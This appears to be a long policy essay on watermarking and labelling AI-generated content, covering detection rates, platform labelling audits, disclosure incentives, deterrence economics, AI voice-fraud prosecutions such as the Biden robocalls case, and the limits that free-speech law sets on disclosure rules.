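Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that the model draws several candidates for the next token in its usual way, then a knockout tournament based on the key selects one. The detector recalculates a score for each token and averages the scores instead of counting favoured words, but length matters for the same reason. The method also needs the model to have a choice of tokens. After the words "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" will do, so the key cannot affect the choice.

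### Signed metadata, and how well marks survive

Signed provenance metadata is a record attached to a file and signed with a private cryptographic key by the company that generates the file. Anyone can use a public key to check that the company issued the record and that nobody has changed it. Because this check involves no statistics, it works equally well for large and small files. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) adds that metadata can carry more information than a watermark, such as how someone edited a picture.

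But the record can be separated from the content. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) describes signed metadata as fully reliable but easily removed, and available only in richer file formats, which presumably excludes text pasted into a message. OpenAI puts both kinds of mark on its images so that one may survive if the other does not. Depending on the kind of mark, people can lose it by accident, remove it deliberately or forge it. OpenAI's public checking tool therefore gives no firm conclusion about an image's origin when it finds no mark.

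Watermarks survive ordinary handling better in some media than in others. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, tested publicly available watermarks from Google and Meta on five samples each of text, audio, images and video. In text and audio, detectors found the mark in 9 of 10 untouched samples but in only 1 of 20 altered ones. In images and video, they found it in all 10 untouched samples and 19 of 20 altered ones. The test was tiny, but the difference between media was very large. If that difference holds for other systems, cloned voices will be harder to detect by watermark than synthetic faces.

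The EU requires marks to be robust, but Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday point out that no law, standard or code yet defines how much alteration a mark must survive. A company can therefore install a weak watermark and still call it robust.

### The dispute over Anthropic's text watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that every Claude model launched on or after 2 August would watermark its text. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to Europe. It has since added the watermark to many older models, according to its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

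The company said that the watermark had no practical effect on quality, added no hidden characters and could not identify a user. Many users did not believe this. According to Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, they complained that the mark would spoil code, that it secretly identified people, that it was too easy to remove to be useful, and that it was impossible to avoid. The last two complaints contradict each other, and published research supports neither, since these marks tend to survive light editing but not heavy rewriting.

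The main argument of *Watermarks Without Verification* is that outsiders could check almost none of this. They could confirm that the text contained no hidden characters, which it did not. But Anthropic had not released matching outputs with and without the watermark, or the settings it used. Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, with these results:

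- **Prose.** On 500 prompts, the watermark changed the text no more than running the same model again with a different random seed did.
- **Code.** On 364 programming problems, one model's success rate fell from 63.8 to 60.7 percent. The other's did not measurably change.
- **Detection.** With the detector set to flag 1 percent of unmarked passages by mistake, it caught 39 percent of marked prose passages of 200 tokens, and 56 to 59 percent of those with 400. On code it did little better than guessing.

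The watermark did little damage to the code, so the users' complaint was mostly misplaced. But the watermark was also little help in identifying where the code came from.

OpenAI reports better detection for its own text watermark. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, puts detection at about 80 percent for 200-token passages, with the same 1 percent target for false alarms. Detection falls to 17 percent when 25 percent of the words are changed. These results and the earlier ones come from different models and detectors, so they do not show which watermark is better. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations.

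No test on the text can settle whether a watermark identifies users, because a company could give each customer a different key and find out who generated a text by checking which key matched. Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor the key contains anything that would identify a user. Nobody has shown otherwise, but only an independent audit of the keys could confirm it. A traceable mark would help the police find people who commit fraud, but companies could also use it to find whistleblowers.

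Access to detectors has improved since the dispute began. Anthropic now offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and some others. That meets part of the objection, although the company still decides who may use it. OpenAI is offering its detector to researchers first. Google said in a reply on its developer forum that it has no public tool for checking text from its hosted Gemini models. The clerk who gets a suspicious email therefore has no general way to check it for any of these marks. Images are easier to check because all three companies offer tools for them.

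### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model. Whoever runs it controls the software that generates the output, and so decides whether the output carries a mark. A thief who builds a system on such a model will not add one. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* predicts that unmarked text will remain available from these models and from companies outside the EU's jurisdiction.

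*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the European duty began. Only 19 put a machine-readable mark on at least some of their images. These included 8 of the 10 companies running their own models and 11 of the other 40 services. Some developers of open models supplied watermarking software with them, but many services that used those models produced images without a detectable watermark. Article 50 has presumably raised these figures among companies that a European authority can fine.

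The law also removes a commercial reason for leaving content unmarked. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival did not (cited in Willison, 2024). When every large company has to mark its output, none of them loses customers to another by doing so. But the customers most determined to avoid marks can still download an open-weight model, and they probably include many of the people the law is mainly intended to reach.

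### What four platforms label

*Drowning in AI Slop*, the September 2026 audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, provides the best evidence on how much deceptive content gets a label. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts by searching for 15 words connected with public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five connected with AI, such as "madewithai". They examined 500 of the posts by hand, using the Commission's definition of a deepfake.

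The experts found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts from the searches about public risks. Only 14 of those 43, or 33 percent, carried one of the platform's AI labels. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views, enough to give the platforms reason to examine them.

With only 43 deepfakes, statistical uncertainty alone means the true rate for posts like these could be anywhere from about 20 to 48 percent. The experts also counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. They found no clear signs in five posts that the platform had labelled as AI.

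Platforms labelled AI content much more often when it came from the searches about AI. One likely reason is that people who write "madewithai" under a video are not hiding its origin, and may add the label themselves or leave the marks in place. Labels that depend heavily on the poster's honesty would produce this pattern.

In a second test, Rijsbosch and colleagues checked whether platforms label AI content that the uploader does not declare. They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files carried standard provenance signals. A day after the files were uploaded, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, had run a similar test earlier in 2026 with content from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

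| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test | Labelled in the September audit |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The two tests used different tools and files, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the rise at Instagram is so large that its detection has probably improved. The results also suggest why the rate for deepfakes in circulation is only 33 percent. Platforms do reasonably well with files straight from a mainstream AI tool, but much of what people post has been through other software first or came from a tool that never marked it.

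Platforms also remove some provenance signals themselves. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find. Only TikTok consistently added its own AI label to the downloaded file. A stranger who downloads the satirical video from one network and posts it on another may therefore unintentionally remove the record of its origin.

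Viewers also do not see every label a platform applies. On Instagram, only 60 percent of the AI labels were visible without opening the post's description. The figure was 82 percent on YouTube and 100 percent on TikTok and X.

### What enforcement figures can measure

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms report their moderation decisions to a public database. Rijsbosch and colleagues could not use it to find out how often the four platforms label content, because it offers no way to pick out labelling decisions. Only Instagram's entries allowed a meaningful breakdown for synthetic media. Between January 2025 and September 2026, 9.31 percent of its reported decisions concerned content tagged as synthetic, and in 99.97 percent of those it removed the content or showed it to fewer people. Instagram evidently removes or restricts many fakes without labelling them, so a platform with a low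 labelling rate may still be acting against fakes in other ways.

China's labelling duty is broader than Europe's. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes China as the only country whose nationwide rules strictly require labels on AI content of every kind in any public online space. The number of accounts that Chinese authorities punished would show how active they were, but not what share of deceptive posts still lacked a label. Measuring that share requires an independent sample, like the one in the European audit.

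Coverage also varies with the size and type of platform. Gao and colleagues examined the published policies of 40 popular platforms in spring 2025 and found that almost a third had no explicit rules for AI content. A fraudster whose advertisement is labeled on one platform can therefore try another.

### Who discloses and who conceals

Platforms rely on users to declare some of the AI content that software misses. In the September audit, creators had added roughly 40 percent of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a mathematical model of that decision. Each creator in it can make a post by hand, use AI and disclose it, or use AI and conceal it. The creator's expected profit in each case is:

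- By hand: *1 − r − c*
- AI, disclosed: *(1 − r)fv − δc*
- AI, concealed: *(1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc*

A post made by hand is worth 1 and costs *c* to make. An AI post is worth *v* and costs a fraction *δ* as much. The platform keeps a share *r* of the revenue. Once viewers know a post is AI-generated, they value it at only a fraction *f* of its worth. This fraction varies by creator, since viewers may care a great deal about AI use in a travel diary but hardly at all in a cartoon. The platform catches a concealed AI post with probability *β*, in which case the creator pays a penalty *p* and viewers discount the post by a further factor *k* for the concealment.

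This example uses values from the paper's illustrations: detection that works 60 percent of the time, a trust factor of 0.8, a commission of 30 percent and a production cost of 0.5. It also assumes that AI posts are as good as handmade ones and cost half as much. The table shows what each creator does with no penalty and with a penalty of about 11 percent of what a handmade post earns.

| Value viewers put on a labelled AI post, compared with an unlabelled one | No penalty | Penalty of about 11% |
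|---|---|---|
| Below 51% | Makes it by hand | Makes it by hand |
| 51% to 64% | Uses AI and conceals it | Makes it by hand |
| 64% to 77% | Uses AI and conceals it | Uses AI and discloses it |
| Above 77% | Uses AI and discloses it | Uses AI and discloses it |

Creators disclose when their viewers do not much mind AI, and conceal it when their viewers mind more but the savings are still tempting. In this example, a fairly small penalty ends all concealment and also earns the platform the most money.

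The platform's best penalty for concealment falls as AI improves. When AI posts are much better than handmade ones, a penalty that stopped all concealment would also drive away content that viewers enjoy, so the platform does better with a moderate one. Once AI content is good enough, the best penalty is zero. Wu and colleagues find that a platform gains from a disclosure rule only when the quality of AI content and the savings it brings are both moderate. The rule always makes AI use more transparent, but it reduces creators' total profit.

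Platforms may also not want good detection. In the model, once AI content is valuable enough, better detection lowers the platform's profit because more good posts get labeled and lose viewers. A government that leaves enforcement to platforms should therefore expect weaker enforcement as AI content becomes more popular.

This model counts only profit, not the losses of people who were deceived. A rule could be worth enforcing for their sake even when it costs the platform money. The model also assumes that creators whose viewers dislike AI can make their posts by hand instead. The swindler behind the celebrity endorsement cannot do that, because the actor would not agree to appear. He will conceal the AI unless the expected penalty exceeds what he hopes to steal. Losing a week-old account is a very small penalty for him, so penalties of this kind should deter travel bloggers much more than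 swindlers.

### Too many labels, and labels on genuine work

A rule can also fail by labelling so much content that people stop noticing the labels. To guard against this, Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, wants regulators to require independent tests of whether people understand a label and how often they wrongly conclude that unlabelled content is authentic. These tests would measure success better than the number of labels a platform applies.

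Machine-readable marks can show that AI processed something but not how much it contributed. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude only to tidy up or translate a press release could end up with an AI watermark on it. Anthropic says that light proofreading may change too few words for a detector to notice, but a translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that Article 50 neither requires nor forbids marks for standard editing.

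The same thing can happen to a genuine photograph. Anthropic warns that a converted file can carry a Claude mark even if its contents came from elsewhere. Suppose the hotel uses Claude to convert a real photograph of a room into another format, and a booking website labels every picture that carries the mark as AI-generated. The label would be misleading, even though the mark correctly shows that AI processed the file. YouTube lets creators remove labels applied by its internal detection system, but not those based on more reliable signals. A cryptographic signature would normally count as reliable, so a similar appeal might not help the owner of a converted photograph. A false label on a news photograph would also add to the liar's dividend.

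Detectors also make plain mistakes, and a low error rate can still produce many of them. Suppose a newspaper checks 10,000 letters from readers, 500 of them written by AI, with a detector that catches 80 percent of AI letters and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will flag 400 AI letters and 95 human ones, so about one in five flagged readers will be innocent. The public seems to expect false accusations. Willison reports that 69 percent of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed thought technology for detecting cheating would lead to them.

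### What a label tells a viewer

An invented example shows how these failures combine. Suppose that 5 percent of all posts on a platform are deceptive AI content, 25 percent are harmless AI content and 70 percent are human-made. The platform labels 33 percent of the deceptive AI posts, as in the audit, and 60 percent of the harmless ones, whose makers have less reason to hide anything. It labels no human-made posts. Out of 10,000 posts, the numbers are:

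| Kind of post | Labelled | Unlabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive AI | 165 | 335 | 500 |
| Harmless AI | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Human-made | 0 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| All posts | 1,665 | 8,335 | 10,000 |

Before checking for a label, a viewer should assume a 5 percent chance that a post is deceptive AI content. That chance rises to 9.9 percent if the post has a label (165 out of 1,665) and falls only to 4.0 percent if it doesn't (335 out of 8,335). Viewers who distrusted every labelled post would be wrong about nine in ten of them, and would still see two thirds of the deceptive posts without any warning.

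Better coverage would help a great deal. If the platform labelled 90 percent of the deceptive AI posts and nothing else changed, the chance that a post was deceptive AI content would be 0.6 percent for an unlabelled post and 23 percent for a labelled one. Most labels would still be on harmless content, because there is much more of it. The example also leaves out deceptive posts that people make without AI. These would all be unlabelled, so the chance that an unlabelled post was deceptive would be higher than 0.6 percent.

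### What partial coverage is good for

Supporters of disclosure reply that labels can be useful without reaching everything. Rijsbosch and colleagues conclude that platforms already provide transparency on a large scale. In their hand-checked sample, 58 percent of the AI-generated and computer-rendered posts carried either a platform label or another visible disclosure. Progress also seems to have been quick, since an August 2025 study they cite of TikTok accounts run by AI agents found that TikTok itself had labelled only 1 percent of the posts.

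Platforms can also combine a mark with other evidence to decide what to review. In the invented example, a moderator would find about one deceptive post in every 10 labelled posts, compared with about one in every 25 unlabelled posts. If a labelled post also came from a new account and linked to an investment fund, the moderator would have good reason to review it first.

Investigators gain even more, since they need the swindler to make only one mistake. Suppose he runs ten versions of the celebrity endorsement, each with an independent 33 percent chance of getting a label. The platform then has a 98 percent chance of labelling at least one, which could lead investigators to the account and the other nine. But the chances are independent only if his mistakes are unrelated. If he made all ten advertisements on his own computer with software that adds no marks, they would probably all go unlabelled.

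## Whether liability deters impersonators and compensates victims

To punish the swindler behind a fraudulent advertisement or repay the investors, somebody has to find not only the account but the person who used it, then win a case against him and collect his money. Liability does not compensate victims unless all of this happens, and it does not deter impersonators who expect to avoid it.

### Shavell's four factors

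Shavell's 1984 comparison of liability and regulation was about accidents. Someone doing something useful, such as running a factory, has to decide how much to spend on safety, and a good rule makes that person take every precaution that is worth its cost. Whether liability or regulation does this better depends on four factors: knowledge of the risk, ability to pay, the chance of a lawsuit and administrative cost.

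A hotel knows better than any regulator whether its picture matches the room, which favours liability. That knowledge advantage matters much less when a thief impersonates someone on a video call to trick a clerk into sending the employer's money. A regulator who sets safety standards for a factory has to weigh the danger against the value of what the factory makes, but a regulator needs no inside knowledge to decide that this kind of fraud should be prevented.

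Liability is a weak deterrent against people who are judgment-proof, meaning that they cannot pay what a court orders. Someone with $100,000 has no more to lose from a $10 million judgment than from a $100,000 one, and so has too little reason to avoid the larger harm. This problem hardly affects most hotels, but it is severe for a thief who keeps stolen money in cryptocurrency or in other people's names, because he can be rich without owning anything a court can seize.

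Victims may also fail to sue. In accident law, this tends to happen when the harm is spread thinly over many people, takes years to appear, or is hard to trace to whoever caused it. Impersonators are usually harder to trace than drivers who cause crashes, because they plan from the start not to be found, and a synthetic face and voice help them hide.

Liability is generally cheaper to administer than mandatory labelling, because courts deal only with cases where something went wrong, while a labelling duty adds a cost to every AI picture, including the harmless ones. But each fraud case can be very expensive, especially when the police need evidence from several countries.

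Shavell showed in a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. Regulators demand the wrong amount of care because they lack perfect information. Liability produces too little care because some people expect to escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages. Regulation can set a minimum standard of care for those people, and liability can give others a reason to exceed it.

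The model assumes that a regulator can make people take precautions before anything goes wrong. For example, a safety inspector can make a factory install a valve even if the factory could never pay for the damage from an explosion. This assumption fails for phone scammers because nobody can inspect them before they call.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Economists usually treat deterrence as a comparison of expected costs and gains, an approach that Gary Becker made famous in 1968. In its simplest form, a sanction deters a calculating offender if

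*p × S > g*

Here *p* is the chance that he bears the sanction, *S* is its size, and *g* is what he gains from the offence.

Suppose a thief makes $40,000 from a fraud with a cloned voice and has a 0.5 percent chance of ever having to pay for it. To deter him, the sanction would have to exceed $8 million, because 0.5 percent of $8 million is $40,000. But if a court can collect only $100,000 from him, his expected loss is $500, whether the award is $8 million or $20 million. If money were the only sanction, the chance of making him pay would have to exceed 40 percent.

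Prison changes the calculation because even a penniless thief has his freedom to lose. The table shows how many dollars a year of freedom would have to be worth to him before the fraud stopped being worthwhile, assuming that a court takes his $100,000 and also sends him to prison for four years.

| Chance of punishment | Total sanction needed | Cost he must put on each year in prison |
|---|---|---|
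| 0.5% | $8 million | About $2 million |
| 5% | $800,000 | $175,000 |
| 10% | $400,000 | $75,000 |
| 40% | $100,000 | Nothing, since the money is enough |

Many people would value a year of freedom at $75,000, but probably far fewer thieves value it at $2 million. Prison also stops the thief from calling anyone else for four years, but it returns no money to his victims, and he will earn little there to repay them with.

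Real offenders seem to care much more about the chance of punishment than the length of the sentence, although doubling either has the same effect in the formula. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's review of the research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found much stronger evidence for the deterrent effect of the certainty of being caught than for that of longer sentences. One reason may be that offenders give little weight to the distant future. In *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia* (2005), David Lee and Justin McCrary studied young people arrested in Florida and found only a small drop in offending when they turned eighteen, even though courts then start to treat offenders as adults and expected punishments rise sharply.

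Most research of this kind concerns street crime, and professional fraudsters may plan further ahead. Still, the research weakens the case for the proposed AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would lengthen sentences without helping the police catch fraudsters.

A thief who repeats the fraud takes the risk again each time. If each fraud carries an independent 0.5 percent chance that he will have to pay, he has a 63 percent chance of having to pay at least once over 200 frauds. By the end of those frauds, he has taken $8 million from 200 victims.

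### What victims lose and recover

The $40,000 in the example is close to the average loss in American complaints about AI fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) first counted these complaints separately in its report on 2025. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the main figures.

| | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referring to AI | 22,364 | $893 million | About $40,000 |
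| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion | About $21,000 |

AI was involved in 2.2 percent of complaints and 4.3 percent of losses. Investment fraud, as in the celebrity endorsement example, accounted for $632 million of the AI losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is a small part of the $8.6 billion that victims reported losing to all investment fraud. The cloned executive belongs to the family of frauds called business email compromise, in which criminals often pose as an executive or a supplier. IC3 puts losses from these frauds at $3 billion.

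The AI figures depend on victims mentioning AI. Victims who still believe the voice on the phone was real will not mention it, and those who answered a well-written email cannot tell whether a language model wrote it. The FBI accepts that its count may be too low. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the total "a floor, not a ceiling", which is a little too confident, because some complainants may have wrongly blamed AI or bought into a fake investment that was advertised as using AI. Still, the count probably misses more cases than it wrongly includes.

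If the true AI losses within IC3's total were ten times the counted ones, they would make up about 43 percent of it, and the rest would still come from frauds that no AI labelling rule covers. IC3's total also leaves out losses that victims never reported, and AARP, an American organization for older people, thinks that reported losses are only a fraction of the true ones.

Victims can recover money fastest without going to court. If they report a transfer soon enough, IC3 can alert the banks, which may freeze the money before the thief moves it on. IC3 reported that in 2023 it tried this for about 3,000 frauds involving $758 million, and that banks froze $538 million. That is 71 percent of the money in those cases, but only about 4 percent of the $12.5 billion that victims reported losing that year. Recovery this way depends more on speed than on fault, because the banks do not have to know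 who the thief is or whether AI made the voice.

*To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 paper from the American think tank Third Way, estimated that the authorities took action against the culprit in about 3 of every 1,000 online crimes reported to the FBI. The estimate is rough, covers more than fraud, and predates cheap voice cloning. One criminal can also account for hundreds of reports, so the chance that a particular criminal eventually faces charges is higher than 0.3 percent. But for a single fraud, the 0.5 percent in the example does not look too pessimistic.

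A conviction often produces little money either. American judges regularly order fraudsters to pay their victims restitution, but many offenders can't pay. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Criminal Restitution* (2018) reports that federal offenders owed $110 billion in restitution at the end of the 2016 fiscal year, and that prosecutors considered $100 billion of it uncollectible because the offenders could not pay. These sums cover every kind of federal crime, not just fraud, but they show that thieves abroad are not the only ones who are judgment-proof. British victims of payment fraud do much better because their refunds come from banks.

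### The Biden robocalls

The man behind the calls that imitated President Biden before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024 was an identifiable American who admitted arranging them. His case therefore shows how liability works when finding the impersonator is not the main difficulty.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script that told Democrats to "save" their votes for November. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, describes how the message was made and sent. A street magician Kramer knew used ElevenLabs' software to produce it in Biden's voice for $150. Two days before the primary, a calling company Kramer had hired placed 9,581 calls. The calls displayed the phone number of a prominent local Democrat, who knew nothing about the message and spent that evening answering strangers' questions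 about it.

Investigators traced the calls back through the companies that had handled them. An industry group identified Lingo Telecom as the carrier that had put some of the calls on the network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, which led investigators to an affiliated company, Voice Broadcasting, and its client Kramer. Each business had a record of who had passed it the calls. The investors in the celebrity endorsement example would be much better off if every advertisement came with similar records.

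In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for displaying a false number with intent to defraud and cause harm. It did not have to prove that anyone had believed the message or stayed at home because of it. The law allowed up to $14,067 per call. The commission started from $1,000 per call, doubled that because Kramer had acted deliberately and caused substantial harm, and multiplied the result by the 3,000 calls its staff had checked. Kramer never gave a substantive reply. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that he had refused to pay.

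Kramer may not have to pay his FCC fine, at least for now. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. AT&T* that an FCC fine imposed under the procedure used in that case creates no obligation to pay until the government sues and wins before a jury. Until then, the person fined owes no interest, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid fine against them. Kramer was not a party to the case, but the commission sent him the same kind of notice, so the ruling presumably covers his fine too. The Justice Department would have until September 2029 to sue, and it can choose not to.

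AT&T and Verizon, the companies in that case, had paid their fines of about $57 million and $47 million before challenging them. Unlike Kramer, they have to deal with the FCC every year. According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the ruling could make companies more willing to refuse payment and wait for a trial, although a trial costs money and can damage a company's reputation.

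Lingo settled with the FCC, agreeing to follow a compliance plan and pay $1 million, which the National Law Review reports was half of what the commission had proposed. The FCC's *Order* (2024) concerns Lingo's apparent violations of rules that require American telephone companies to sign calls cryptographically to vouch for the number displayed. The false number got through despite this system because a company in the chain did not use it properly. An AI company can sign the provenance record of a picture in much the same way, and signed AI content could be false for the same reason.

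The criminal case against Kramer failed. In May 2024 the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) announced 13 felony charges of voter suppression and 13 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. Kramer went on trial in June 2025 on 22 counts, and the jury acquitted him of them all (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). He told the jurors that the calls were a warning about AI, his "one good deed this year". He also argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was only a straw poll. New Hampshire had held it in defiance of the Democratic National Committee, without Biden's name on the ballot. Juries do not give reasons, so it is not known whether either argument persuaded them.

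The League of Women Voters, a group that promotes voting, joined three New Hampshire voters in a civil suit against Kramer. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) records that all three had realized the call was not from Biden and had voted anyway. They would therefore have had no claim for fraud. They sued instead under laws that set fixed damages, which entitled each voter to $500 under the federal statute on recorded calls and $2,000 under two New Hampshire election laws. Those sums were tripled to a total of $7,500 per voter because Kramer had acted knowingly. In November 2025 the court ordered him to pay that amount and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country.

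Kramer did not come to court, so the judge took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. The decision is a rather weak precedent, because nobody argued Kramer's side and the court assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act that the plaintiffs relied on. A lawyer for the League of Women Voters nevertheless called it a "critical precedent". Kramer said he would not pay this money either, but Voice Broadcasting and Life agreed to a judgment. The League reports that in it they acknowledged that the calls could have intimidated voters.

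Only three people who received the calls sued. The same award for each of the 9,581 calls would have come to about $72 million.

Nearly two years after the calls, Kramer owed $22,500 under a court order and faced a $6 million fine, and was refusing to pay either. Lingo's $1 million penalty was payable to the government, not to voters. The legal response had therefore produced almost no compensation. Its deterrent effect is harder to judge. Kramer escaped prison, but he spent over a year facing the possibility of decades there, which would frighten most political consultants. However, he said his aim was to provoke new rules on AI, and publicity served that aim. The FCC thought that he had originally hoped not to be caught. If so, the chance of punishment looked small to him when he was deciding whether to make the calls.

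### A conviction for cloning a voice

Prosecutors in Florida had more success against David Anthony Sanchez, who impersonated the online streamer N3ON. A federal judge sentenced him to 47 months in prison in November 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026). Sanchez set up accounts that appeared to belong to N3ON and used them to persuade the organizers of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on internet culture, that the streamer would promote it. He posed as both N3ON and N3ON's representative, signed agreements in the streamer's name, and confirmed the deal with an AI recording of the streamer's voice. The victims sent him about $260,000 in cryptocurrency.

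Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft. As in the pending New York case over cloned executives, prosecutors didn't need a law specific to AI. The identity theft charge is particularly useful against impersonators because it adds a mandatory two years to any other sentence. It accounts for about half of Sanchez's 47-month sentence.

Newsroom America's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months for AI Voice Impersonation* (2026) reports that Sanchez must also pay restitution, but the victims may still not get their money back. He had converted much of the cryptocurrency into dollars and used the money for himself, so how much he repays will depend on what he has left and what he earns later.

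Sanchez's conviction is good evidence that existing law can punish AI impersonation, but a single case cannot show how often it does. He lived in the United States, within the jurisdiction of the court that sentenced him, and many impersonators do not. One well-publicized sentence will not raise *p* very far for a thief who works from a country that will not extradite him.

The organizers were checking whether N3ON had really agreed, so a label identifying the voice on the recording as synthetic would have told them what they needed to know and might have protected them. But Sanchez had a strong incentive to leave the label off.

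### Defendants with something to lose

Supporters of liability can fairly object that any law works least well against thieves. Hotels, advertisers, political campaigns and software companies are easy to find, have assets, and usually want to stay in business. Their chance of having to pay is much higher than 0.5 percent, and they have the money to pay a judgment. In the robocall case, the companies all settled, while Kramer resisted.

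Ordinary damages can be too small to deter even a solvent company. If a hotel misleads 2,000 guests at a cost of €100 each, and one guest in a hundred sues and wins, the hotel pays €2,000 and keeps €198,000. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell proposed multiplying the award by the inverse of the chance that the wrongdoer will have to pay. Here each successful guest would receive €10,000, and the hotel's expected payment would equal the harm it did.

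Few courts would multiply damages by a hundred, and many countries do not allow punitive damages. But group lawsuits, fixed damages and fines from a consumer protection agency can have a similar effect, because the hotel can pay. Multiplying damages by the same method would give an $8 million award against the thief in the earlier example, but he would ignore it.

Supporters of liability also point out that people who ignore fraud law will ignore a labelling duty. A thief who accepts the risk of 20 years in prison for wire fraud will not be deterred by a fine for a missing label, and if he cannot pay damages, he cannot pay the fine. In either case, an authority would have to find him first. The weaknesses Shavell identified in liability therefore apply equally to a labelling duty that falls on the thief.

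The difficulty of finding and deterring thieves is not an objection to requiring AI companies to mark their output. ElevenLabs, for example, is much easier to find than a thief who uses its software, and a company with customers and investors has a lot to lose from a large fine. The company adds the mark whether or not the thief fears punishment, although he may still avoid or remove it. The thief's indifference to the law is therefore an argument against labels that deployers must add, but not against marks that providers must build in.

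Fraud law may still deter some people even when arrest rates are low. Anyone with a computer can now clone an employer's voice, yet most people who are short of money do not try. Conscience is part of the reason, and fear of prison probably is too. Fraud figures cover only the frauds that happened, not any that the law prevented. Liability probably most deters people who have a job, a home and a reputation, and least deters professional criminals abroad.

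Disclosure duties can also make liability easier to enforce against a known defendant. One of the New Hampshire laws used against Kramer requires recorded political messages to identify who sent them and who is paying. The voters had to show only that this information was missing and that the law entitled them to damages for the omission, not that they had believed the call or lost anything. The law requires the speaker's identity rather than a notice about AI, and it also applies to recordings of human voices. A campaign that expects to raise money and run again has good reason to obey it.

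## Limits that free speech law sets on each approach

One of the laws that New Hampshire voters used against Steve Kramer requires political callers to disclose who is paying. American courts accept some disclosure duties like this one but allow fraud claims much more readily. Two Supreme Court cases about charity fundraisers illustrate the difference.

In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities, even though the figures were true. It suggested that the state publish the figures itself and enforce its fraud laws. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the state alleged that fundraisers for a veterans' charity had told donors that a significant part of each dollar would go to the charity, while keeping 85 cents of it. The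 Court unanimously let the state sue for fraud, although under *Riley* the state could not have required every fundraiser to tell donors where the money goes.

### Fraud and mere falsehood

Fraud is one of the few long-recognized exceptions to the First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech, but falsehood alone is not. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a member of a local water board had broken a federal law by falsely claiming at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor. Six justices voted to strike the law down. Four reasoned that a lie does not lose protection just because it is a lie, although the government may punish lies told to gain money or other benefits. The other two used a less demanding test but thought the law covered too many harmless lies.

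The requirements of a fraud claim also protect honest speakers. In *Telemarketing Associates*, the Court stressed that Illinois had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the fundraisers knew their statement was false, intended to mislead donors and did mislead them. The comedian therefore has a strong free speech defence even if some viewers believe the candidate's confession, while the thief on the video call and the swindler behind the celebrity endorsement have none.

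### When the state can compel a disclosure

Making people say something also restricts their freedom of speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use.

| Test | Where it usually applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech outside commerce | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
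| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

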